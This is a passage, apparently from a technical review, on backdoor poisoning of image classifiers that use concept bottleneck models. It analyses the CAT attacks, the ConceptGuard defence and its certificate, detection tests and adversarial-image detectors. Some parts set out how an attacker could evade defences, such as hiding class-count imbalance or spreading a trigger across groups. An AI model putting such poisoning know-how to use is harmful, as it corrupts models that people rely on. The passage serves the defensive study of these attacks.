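| 4 | 83.0% | 78.8% | 78.6% | 11.6% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% | 26.0% | 16.6% |
| 6 | 84.1% | 80.4% | 80.4% | 23.8% | 20.1% |

The undefended rates are higher than the 35.9% and 87.5% in the main CAT results for the same settings. The difference matters most for CAT with three groups, where the defence lowers the ASR by 14 points from the higher starting rate but by 5 from the lower one.

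Before poisoning, the defence slightly raises accuracy, probably because several networks make better predictions than one. With four groups, the separate models are 78% to 81% accurate and their vote is 83% accurate. Four ordinary CBMs voting together might do as well, but *Guarding the Gate* doesn't test this. Poisoning still lowers the defended four-group model's clean accuracy by more than 4 points.

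The 17.2% for CAT+ with four groups is also a favourable case for the defence. At the same injection rate, triggers of 12, 15, 17 and 23 concepts succeed against the defence 34% to 42% of the time. The 20-concept trigger succeeds 34% of the time when the attacker poisons 10% of the examples. With CAT and a 23-concept trigger, the defence slightly raises the attack success rate, from 20.4% to 23.3% when 2% of the examples are poisoned and from 47.0% to 48.2% when 10% are.

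On AwA, the main result uses six groups and a 17-concept trigger. The ASR falls from 48.2% to 13.7% for CAT and from 63.8% to 9.2% for CAT+. The clean accuracy of the poisoned models rises from about 88% to 91%, or to 90% according to another table in the same paper. But the result depends heavily on the number of groups:

| Groups (AwA) | ASR, CAT | ASR, CAT+ |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.2% | 63.8% |
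| 3 | 28.8% | 57.6% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 67.5% |
| 6 | 13.7% | 9.2% |
| 8 | 9.9% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 5.2% |

Four groups give no protection against CAT, and five give none against CAT+. A developer can't choose the number of groups by measuring the attack success rate (ASR), because that requires knowing the trigger. Using many groups appears safer on AwA, although training takes more computation with each one. More groups aren't always safer, however. On the bird data with 10% of the examples poisoned, CAT+ succeeds 28% of the time against five groups and 44% against ten.

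### A comparison with mismatched numbers

*Guarding the Gate* also tests 13 other target species. On average, the ASR falls from 48% to 14% for CAT and from 59% to 16% for CAT+. These averages probably overstate the benefit, because the undefended figures don't seem to come from matching runs.

The paper gives the injection rate as 5%, but the clean accuracies of its undefended models match, to two decimal places, those that Lai and colleagues report for the same species at 10%. The defended models are about 80% accurate, which is typical of ConceptGuard at 5% and too high for 10%. The attack on the defended models was therefore probably weaker than the attack on the undefended ones.

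Some success rates also appear beside the wrong species. For class 48, *Guarding the Gate* reports that the defence cuts CAT+'s attack success rate from 95.1% to 22.1%, but Lai and colleagues give 4.5% for class 48 and 95.1% for class 52. Nine of the 26 undefended rates match Lai and colleagues' figure for a nearby species in this way, and all nine are higher than their figure for the species named.

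If the figures from Lai and colleagues are correct, the undefended average for CAT+ is 34% instead of 59%. ConceptGuard would still roughly halve that average, but the defended model would be easier to attack than the undefended one for six of the 13 species. The discrepancies may be copying errors, and rerunning both models at the same injection rate would show which figures are correct.

### What the certificate guarantees

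ConceptGuard comes with a proof that a small enough trigger can't change the vote. Each concept belongs to one group, so a trigger of e concepts reaches at most e models. In the worst case, each of those models takes a vote from the winning label and gives it to a rival, which reduces the winner's lead by 2. The label therefore stays the same if

2e ≤ winner's votes − strongest rival's votes,

with 1 subtracted from the right-hand side if the rival would win a tie.

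Suppose all six models vote "sparrow". If an attacker corrupts two of them, sparrow still wins 4–2. If the attacker corrupts three, the vote is tied 3–3, and sparrow wins only if it has the lower class number. The certificate therefore covers two trigger concepts, or three if sparrow wins the tie. In the main experiments the attacker's target is class 0, which wins every tie. With the four groups used for birds, a unanimous vote is certified against only one trigger concept if the rival class wins ties.

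The actual attack changes 20 concepts on birds and 17 on AwA. Certifying a label against any 20-concept trigger would take at least 41 models in full agreement, unless ties were broken in that label's favour. Split among 41 models, the 116 bird concepts would leave each with fewer than three on average, which is very little for telling 200 species apart. *Guarding the Gate* gives an algorithm for computing certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the model provably classifies correctly under attack, but reports no values. With at most ten groups, the basic formula gives a certified accuracy of zero against the 20-concept trigger.

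### Does the clustering confine a real trigger?

The certificate is based on the number of trigger concepts because, in the worst case, each one lies in a different group. If all 20 were in the same group, they would corrupt only one vote. A certificate based on the number of affected groups could be much stronger, but only if the clustering kept the trigger concepts together.

*Guarding the Gate* doesn't report how the trigger concepts were distributed across the groups. On AwA, six groups have an average of 14 concepts each, so a 17-concept trigger wouldn't fit in a group of average size. On the bird dataset, four groups have an average of 29 concepts each, so a 20-concept trigger could fit in one. But if those 20 concepts were spread at random over four equal groups, there would be about a 99% chance that every group contained at least one.

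Clustering by text should do better than chance when the trigger concepts have similar names. However, CAT and CAT+ choose concepts by their statistical relation to the target class, not by their names. For a crow, CAT+ might choose a black wing, a black bill and a black tail. A text encoder could group these by colour or separate them by body part. The paper acknowledges that related concepts may not be close in meaning.

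An attacker who knows the concept names can also run the clustering and spread the trigger over most of the groups. Nobody has reported testing ConceptGuard against this attack.

A trigger that reaches every group may still be weaker within each one. With four groups, each model sees an average of five of the trigger's 20 concepts. Lai and colleagues found that a five-concept trigger succeeded only 2% of the time for CAT and 28% for CAT+ in undefended bird models at 5% injection. ConceptGuard may therefore work mainly by splitting the trigger into weaker parts, which would explain why it helps in cases the certificate doesn't cover.

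### The false labels reach every group

In the sparrow example, the wing and bill models don't receive the tail trigger, but they still train on sparrows labelled "hawk". ConceptGuard doesn't divide the labels, so every model trains on all the false ones.

The certificate compares the poisoned model with one trained on a "certified training dataset", which *Guarding the Gate* describes as the original data without a trigger. If that means the original data with its true labels, the proof fails, because the attacker has changed every model's training data and the false labels could, in the worst case, change every vote.

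The proof closely follows an earlier one for text classifiers in *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023), which handles the labels explicitly. For attacks that relabel examples, TextGuard's certified dataset keeps the false labels and leaves out only the trigger. A model that isn't given the trigger therefore has the same training data with or without it, so the proof works. But the certificate guarantees only that adding the trigger does no further harm, and doesn't limit the damage from the false labels.

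The clean-label version of CAT avoids this problem because it does not change the labels, so the certificate fits it better than it fits the dirty-label attack used in the experiments.

In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) describe a similar voting method that divides the input features among the models. Because a single false label could sway every model, they propose dividing the training examples as well. Each false label, like a trigger concept, then affects at most one vote. In another version, every model sees all the examples but only its own share of the labels, so the models lose less information.

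Neither version could certify a bird model against CAT at a realistic scale. Poisoning 5% of the bird examples adds about 300 false labels. A unanimous vote would need more than 640 models to withstand those labels and 20 trigger concepts. If the training set were divided equally, each model would have about nine photographs, or nine labels in the second version, from which to learn 200 species.

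ConceptGuard's certificate also doesn't cover attacks through the image. In TextGuard, each model receives only its own group of words, so a trigger word can't affect models in other groups. In ConceptGuard, every model predicts its own concepts from the whole image, so one perturbation could change all the votes, even if the trigger concepts belong to a single group. The certificate applies only when someone edits the trigger concepts directly, as in the controlled CAT test.

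### Can methods for accidental errors help?

Researchers have also developed methods for training CBMs on annotations with accidental errors. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* combines two of these methods and tests them on randomly flipped annotations.

The training method is sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step, it moves the model's weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most steeply, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. A network with such weights tends to be less sensitive to wrong annotations.

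The other method is a form of test-time intervention. It ranks the predicted concepts by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at a value of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. A person then corrects the most uncertain ones. The experiments use the true concept values in place of a person's corrections.

| Label accuracy on birds | No wrong annotations | 20% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.3% | 50.3% | 4.0% |
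| Sharpness-aware training | 79.0% | 54.2% | 5.0% |
| Standard training, 5 concepts corrected | 81.8% | 71.2% | 6.9% |
| Sharpness-aware training, 5 concepts corrected | 86.2% | 75.2% | 8.0% |

With 20% of the annotations wrong, a model that combines sharpness-aware training with corrections is slightly more accurate than a standard model trained on clean annotations, though the standard model gets no corrections. Most of the gain comes from the corrections. Sharpness-aware training adds about 4 points at this noise level and nearly 5 with no noise, so it seems to improve the model generally and offer little specific protection against annotation errors. Neither method restores the model's accuracy when 40% of the annotations are wrong.

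Random errors are a poor test for a backdoor because they mostly contradict one another. If 100 hawks have hooked bills and 20% of those annotations are wrong, the model can still learn the right concept from the other 80. CAT's errors all follow the same rule, and if the trigger is rare in the clean data, few examples contradict that rule. If 20% of the annotations were flipped at random, the probability of one particular set of 20 errors appearing in a given example would be about 10⁻¹⁴.

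Noise at 20% also corrupts far more annotations than CAT at 5% injection. The noise gives an average bird about 22 wrong concepts out of 112, while CAT overwrites less than 1% of all annotations. A training method can cope well with noise and still let the model learn the attacker's rule.

*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* also tests a setting somewhat closer to a backdoor, in which concept annotations are wrong only in examples whose labels are also wrong. Uncertainty still helped to identify the concepts most affected by the noise. But the experiment doesn't plant a trigger, so it doesn't measure whether the method would stop an attacker.

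Correcting uncertain concepts could miss a trigger. In the controlled CAT test, the trigger values are exactly 0 or 1, so they have zero entropy and rank last in uncertainty. A person who corrected five other concepts might still change the label, but the trigger would remain. An image that made g output the trigger confidently would cause the same problem.

Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour a preferred output over an alternative, is another approach to annotation errors. Penaloza and colleagues (2025) adapted it to CBMs to make them less sensitive to mislabelled concepts. But if the preferences come from the annotations, an attacker who controls some annotations can make the trigger the preferred output for those examples.

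Lai and colleagues likewise distinguish accidental mislabelling from a deliberate trigger, but they don't test either of these methods against CAT. To test them directly, researchers could train models on the same CAT-poisoned data with and without each method and compare the attack success rates. The test should also include a trigger chosen by someone who knows the training method.

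## Does a readable concept layer help defenders notice an attack?

A readable concept layer gives a defender more to check than an ordinary classifier, which outputs only a label. If a bird classifier outputs "hawk" and reports a hooked bill, a person can check whether the bird in the photograph has one, whether hawks have hooked bills, and whether the other concepts fit. But in the attacks of Sinha and colleagues, the attacker falsifies the concept layer itself, and a person who trusts it may become more confident in something false. The layer helps only if someone compares it with information the attacker hasn't changed.

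Lai and colleagues tested whether human experts, GPT-4V and an automatic tool could detect the attack in CBMs poisoned with CAT. Much of the other evidence on detection consists of untested arguments or results from other kinds of model.

### The comparison with prototype networks

Baniecki and Biecek argue that backdoors should be easier to find in CBMs than in prototype networks. A prototype network represents typical image parts internally and classifies a new image by how closely the image's parts match the typical ones. Its explanations are pictures, such as a bird's wing paired with a similar wing from the training data.

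One attack replaced each bird part stored in a network called ProtoViT with the car part that the network represented most similarly. The best of three versions still identified 85.7% of birds correctly, compared with 87.2% before the attack, although the smallest version lost nearly 7 percentage points. After the attack, one explanation matched a bird's eye to a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

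Their other attacks planted backdoors in PIP-Net, a prototype network they trained on skin lesions and bone X-rays. A small patch in a corner of the image changes the diagnosis. In an ordinary backdoor, the explanation might highlight the patch and expose the attack. The "disguising" version trains the network to represent images with and without the patch in nearly the same way, so the explanation hardly changes. The "red herring" version drops this requirement and lets the explanation show misleading evidence for the false diagnosis. Across three networks and both medical tasks, the disguised attack changed 75% to 91% of diagnoses and the red herring 78% to 97%. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most about 6 points.

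Baniecki and Biecek give two reasons CBMs should be harder to attack in these ways. A CBM learns its concepts from labels, so it has no stored image parts for an attacker to swap. A person can also compare a named concept with the image, whereas a heatmap shows only where the network found something. They suggest considering CBMs for secure applications, but they didn't test an attack on one. They also wrote in 2025 that no work on CBM backdoors existed, although the first CAT preprint had appeared the year before.

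PIP-Net also computes its label only from a layer of scores that people are meant to interpret, but this didn't prevent the disguise. Any advantage of a CBM must therefore come from the concept names. "White breast: present" is either true or false of a photograph, which makes it much easier to disprove than a claim that two image parts are similar.

Named concepts can still mislead a defender. An attacker could put a sticker on some training images and train g to output a complete, plausible set of false concepts when the sticker is present. The backdoor that Corallo and colleagues planted in front of a fixed logic program works in much the same way. The false concepts would fit the false label and one another, so a defender could detect the attack only by comparing the concepts with the image.

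### What the human test measured

To test how hard CAT is to detect, Lai and colleagues asked three computer vision experts to identify the poisoned vectors among 60 concept vectors from the bird data. The experts knew that 30 of them contained a trigger. GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, did the same task in three trials. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

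| Evaluator | Poisoned vectors flagged, of 30 | Clean vectors flagged, of 30 | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 30 | 29 | 51.7% | 0.674 |
| Expert 2 | 8 | 9 | 48.3% | 0.340 |
| Expert 3 | 1 | 2 | 48.3% | 0.061 |
| GPT-4V, trial 1 | 26 | 30 | 43.3% | 0.605 |
| GPT-4V, trial 2 | 28 | 30 | 46.7% | 0.636 |
| GPT-4V, trial 3 | 29 | 30 | 48.3% | 0.652 |

Lai and colleagues focus on the F1 scores, which make the first expert look far better than the third. In this test,

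F1 = 2 × poisoned vectors flagged / (all vectors flagged + 30).

Someone who flagged all 60 without looking would get an F1 of 60/90 = 0.667. The first expert flagged 59 and got 0.674. The third flagged only three, which explains the very low F1, but was correct about as often as the others. The differences in F1 mostly reflect how readily each expert flagged an item.

All six accuracies are close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4V flagged every clean vector in every trial, so every vector it called clean was poisoned. It was asked whether the concepts had been poisoned, but the prompt didn't describe what a trigger looks like or include a clean example.

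The result supports only the claim that these evaluators couldn't recognise the trigger in the concept vectors. Even that is uncertain for any one evaluator, because the test was small. Someone who could pick the right answer 60% of the time would still score 50% or less in about 7% of tests of this size.

The test doesn't show that CAT would escape detection in an ordinary audit. The experts were told to avoid relying on the images or class labels, but named concepts are useful because people can compare them with those images and labels. The first expert still reported focusing on how the concepts related to the images. If the poisoned examples carried their false labels, all 30 had the same label, and sorting by label would have separated most of them from the clean examples.

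Counting how often each concept appears across the vectors could also reveal a pattern that is hard to see by eye. If all 30 poisoned vectors came from one attack, they shared the same 20 trigger values. Suppose CAT sets those 20 concepts to 1, and each normally appears in a fifth of birds. Each would then appear about 36 times in this mixture, compared with about 12 times in 60 clean vectors. The third expert looked for unusual combinations of concepts but found no consistent pattern.

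Noisy annotations make an attack harder to notice. The first expert complained that many of the examples seemed mislabelled anyway and compared the search to "looking for a needle in a haystack". Lai and colleagues likewise argue that natural errors help hide deliberate ones. This argument is plausible for a single example, but natural errors are unlikely to repeat the same 20 values hundreds of times.

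### Why Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor

Neural Cleanse looks for backdoors that respond to a visible pattern. For each class, it searches for a small pixel pattern that makes the model assign other images to that class. A class with a backdoor should need an unusually small pattern, because the attacker has already trained the model to associate such a pattern with that class. The tool flags classes whose pattern sizes deviate too far from the median.

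Lai and colleagues ran the detector, which flags classes with unusually small patterns, on a bird model poisoned with CAT at a 10% injection rate. It flagged classes 16 and 44, but the attack targeted class 0. The published pattern sizes imply a median of about 25,050. The patterns for the two flagged classes were less than 2% smaller than that, and the pattern for class 0 was slightly larger. If the sizes followed a bell curve, four or five of the 200 classes would have patterns small enough to be flagged by chance, so these two flags are weak evidence of an attack.

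The patterns were probably also very large. If the size refers to a mask over a 256-by-256 image, the median pattern covers about 38% of the picture. A large pattern would make sense, because CAT leaves the training images unchanged and there is no small visible trigger to find.

Another explanation, from Lai and colleagues, is that rare combinations of attributes also occur in nature, so poisoned examples don't stand out statistically. This test can't show whether that is true because it covered only the pixels, not the concept annotations.

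A more relevant test would search f's inputs for a small set of concept values that sends most vectors to one class. This might still fail, because the CAT trigger uses 20 of 116 concepts, and changing fewer than that may be enough to reach some classes in a clean model. Finding a small set would then be poor evidence of a backdoor.

### Counting the training examples

Counting the examples in each class is still the simplest check. Poisoning 10% of CUB's standard training set of 5,994 photographs adds 599 to a species that should have about 30.

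An attacker could avoid such an obvious imbalance in several ways, each with a cost:

- Use many target classes. Spread over 20 species, the 599 photographs would only double the size of each. But each backdoor would then have an injection rate of 0.5%, and the attack is already much weaker at 1%.
- Use the clean-label version of CAT. The counts don't change, but the attacker can poison only the target species' own 30 or so photographs, again 0.5% of the training set. Lai and colleagues report no results for this version.
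- Move real examples of the target species to other classes. This hides the extra examples but teaches the model more false labels.
- Choose a dataset with classes of very different sizes, where one large class wouldn't seem suspicious.

Looking at the photographs would also expose the main attack. At a 10% injection rate, about 95% of the images labelled as the target species show some other bird, and at 1%, about two thirds do. Even at the lower rate, five random photographs from the class would include at least one wrong bird more than 99% of the time. Checking five photographs for each of the 200 species would take 1,000 images. A non-expert could notice gulls and hummingbirds in the same class, though subtler mixtures could be difficult to spot.

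The majority vote that Koh and colleagues apply within each species could act as another safeguard. If none of the 30 real hawks has the trigger concept and the attacker adds 29 poisoned examples that do, the vote removes the trigger value from the annotations. With 31 poisoned examples, the vote assigns it to every hawk. The attacker must therefore more than double the size of the class to preserve the trigger, which makes the count more suspicious. The vote doesn't correct the false labels, and it would be unsuitable for knee X-rays, where the concepts should differ between patients with the same grade.

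An outside model could automatically compare images with their annotations. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes ConceptLens, which uses a separately trained vision-language model to measure how well an image fits a piece of text, such as its label. The paper reports that ConceptLens detects ordinary data poisoning well. Applied to CAT, the method could check whether a photograph labelled "hawk" looks like a hawk and whether its annotated spotted tail is visible. It doesn't rely on the poisoned model's explanations. But the outside model would have to recognise fine differences between birds, and Chang and colleagues note that attackers can fool vision-language models too.

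None of these checks has a published result against CAT. The class counts are in little doubt because they follow directly from how the attack works. We don't yet know how well people or an outside model would find the false annotations.

### Do the predicted concepts fit the predicted class?

Once a model is in use, a defender can compare each predicted concept vector with the known attributes of the predicted class. If the model predicts "hawk" but no hooked bill, either the label or the concept prediction is wrong.

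Comparing predicted concepts with the class annotation works best when all images of a class share one annotation, as in the bird data of Koh and colleagues. If the concept predictor g gets 3% of the 112 concepts wrong on ordinary photographs, its output differs from the species' annotation in three or four places. Suppose a bird has 20 concepts and a confounding attack removes 14 and adds three, roughly the proportions that Sinha and colleagues found. The attack then adds about 17 differences, so an alarm set at 10 differences would probably catch most such attacks.

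The alarm would be much less useful for the joint model that Sinha and colleagues attacked. That model got 13% of the concepts wrong before any attack, or about 15 per photograph, so an alarm set at 10 would go off for many ordinary images. An attack that erases only one concept would also be hard to detect, because a single difference looks like a normal error. Missing such an attack would be serious if the false concept led to treatment.

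Checking whether the concepts fit the label can also help against attacks on the label. The smallest concept change that flips the label may leave most concepts describing the original bird. If a model labels Sridhar's altered albatross a "least auklet" but still reports an albatross's attributes, those attributes won't fit the new label. An attacker who knows about the check would have to make the concepts fit too, which probably requires a larger change to the image. The check would be less effective when the two species have nearly identical annotations.

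When images of the same class have different annotations, the defender has to judge by how often each concept appears in that class. If 95% of hawks have a visible hooked bill, its absence is suspicious. If only 55% do, perhaps because many were photographed from behind, its absence is very weak evidence of an attack. Sinha and colleagues likewise expect erasure to be especially hard to detect when images of one class have different concepts.

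If every hawk has the same concept annotations, the predicted concepts are easy to check against the label, but they add no information for someone who already knows it. If the concepts vary between images with the same label, they add information, but the label is no longer enough to check them. For example, two knees with the same severity grade can have different combinations of bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, so a doctor would have to check the predicted concepts against the X-ray.

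The list of expected attributes must also come from a trustworthy source, and a field guide would be safer than the training data. After CAT poisons 10% of the bird data, about 95% of the training examples in the target class contain the trigger. A defender who calculated the hawk's usual attributes from that data would conclude that the trigger is typical of hawks.

### Detecting adversarial images with concepts

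Researchers have proposed using concepts to detect attacks on networks without a concept layer since at least 2017. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, reports a small test on adversarial images that a network classified as zebras. The concept scores for these images had a different distribution from those for real zebras. The paper suggests recording the usual scores for each class and raising an alert when a suspicious image's scores differ from them, but says this may not be enough for a defence.

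Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, developed a detector of adversarial images for face recognition. They swapped features such as eyes and noses between photographs to find the neurons that respond to them. They then made a second version of the network with these neurons strengthened and the others weakened. The detector flags an image if the two versions recognise different people, on the theory that the original network relied on something other than visible facial features.

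The detector caught 94% of adversarial images on average across seven kinds of attack, and wrongly flagged 9.91% of ordinary ones. That false-alarm rate is high for everyday use. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, the detector would raise about 99 false alarms for every real attack.

In 2019, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini undermined this result with a stronger test, which *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (Ma, Ye and Mehnaz, 2023) revisits. Carlini ignored the detector and generated adversarial images for the original network until one fooled both versions of the network in the same way, and detection fell to 0%.

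Ma and colleagues reproduced this failure with the detector's default settings. When they changed the setting that controls how much the detector strengthens the chosen neurons, the detector caught all of Carlini's images. They had to adjust this setting separately for each attack to match the original results. For one attack that adds a patch to the face, detection rose from 19% with the default to 97% after tuning. A defender can't tune the detector to an attack that hasn't happened yet. Ma and colleagues don't report how many ordinary images the new setting would flag, or whether Carlini's search would succeed again against it.

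In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a module that reads scores for named concepts from the inner layers of an ordinary network. They measure uncertainty by calculating the entropy of these scores, and treat images with high entropy as suspicious.

The detector's AUC is the probability that it rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On photographs of faces, the detector reached 0.974 with a vision transformer and 0.940 with a ResNet-18. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, it reached 0.948 and 0.869, respectively. It beat all six other detectors in the comparison.

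However, high entropy may be a sign of any difficult image. In the ResNet layer used for faces, average entropy was 0.279 overall, 0.307 for ordinary images that the model misclassified and 0.315 for adversarial images. The detector could therefore mistake many ordinary errors for attacks. On ImageNet, average entropy in the chosen ResNet layer was 0.185 overall and 0.186 for adversarial images. The AUC of 0.869 is surprising given such a small difference, and Ding and colleagues don't explain it.

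The detection test uses only the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. An attacker who knew about the detector could include entropy in the search, to find images that make the model confident in the false concepts. The experiment shows that concept scores can reveal a simple attack, but not that they would reveal one designed to avoid detection.

### When does correcting a concept repair the label?

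Correcting a false concept by hand works well if f is sound and the attacker changed only the inputs to f. Suppose an attack on the toy hawk changes its concept vector from (1, 1, 0, 1) to (0.45, 0.2, 0.3, 1). The score falls to −0.3, so the model no longer outputs "hawk". Restoring either the dark wing or the hooked bill to 1 makes the score positive again.

A backdoor can require many more corrections. In the earlier example, poisoning gave 20 irrelevant concepts a weight of 0.25 each, so the full trigger turned a bird with a white breast into a "hawk" with a score of 2.5. If the bird really has four of these concepts, the other 16 are false. Correcting five of them lowers the score to 1.25, but the label stays wrong until 11 are corrected.

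Correcting a concept can even activate a backdoor. The earlier backdoor gave the long tail a weight of 4. If a bird has a white breast and a long tail but g misses the tail, the score is −2.5 and the model correctly outputs "not a hawk". When a birdwatcher adds the missing tail, the score rises to 1.5 and the model outputs "hawk". All the concepts are now correct, but f has learned a false rule about them, so accurate corrections to the concepts can't fix the label.

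An attack that falsifies the concepts but preserves the label may leave no visible mistake to prompt a correction. Correcting only some of the concepts can also make a correct label wrong, as in the earlier knee example. When one concept looks suspicious, it is therefore safest to check the others against the image before relying on the label produced after a correction.

Published experiments provide little evidence of how people would manage this. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert but did not test it against an attacker. Ding and colleagues edited concept scores to correct ordinary mistakes in a network that classifies faces as male or female. When it misclassified a man, they set the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1, which often corrected the label. But they already knew the right answer when they chose these edits, and for a clean-shaven man, the edits would correct the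 label but make the beard score wrong.
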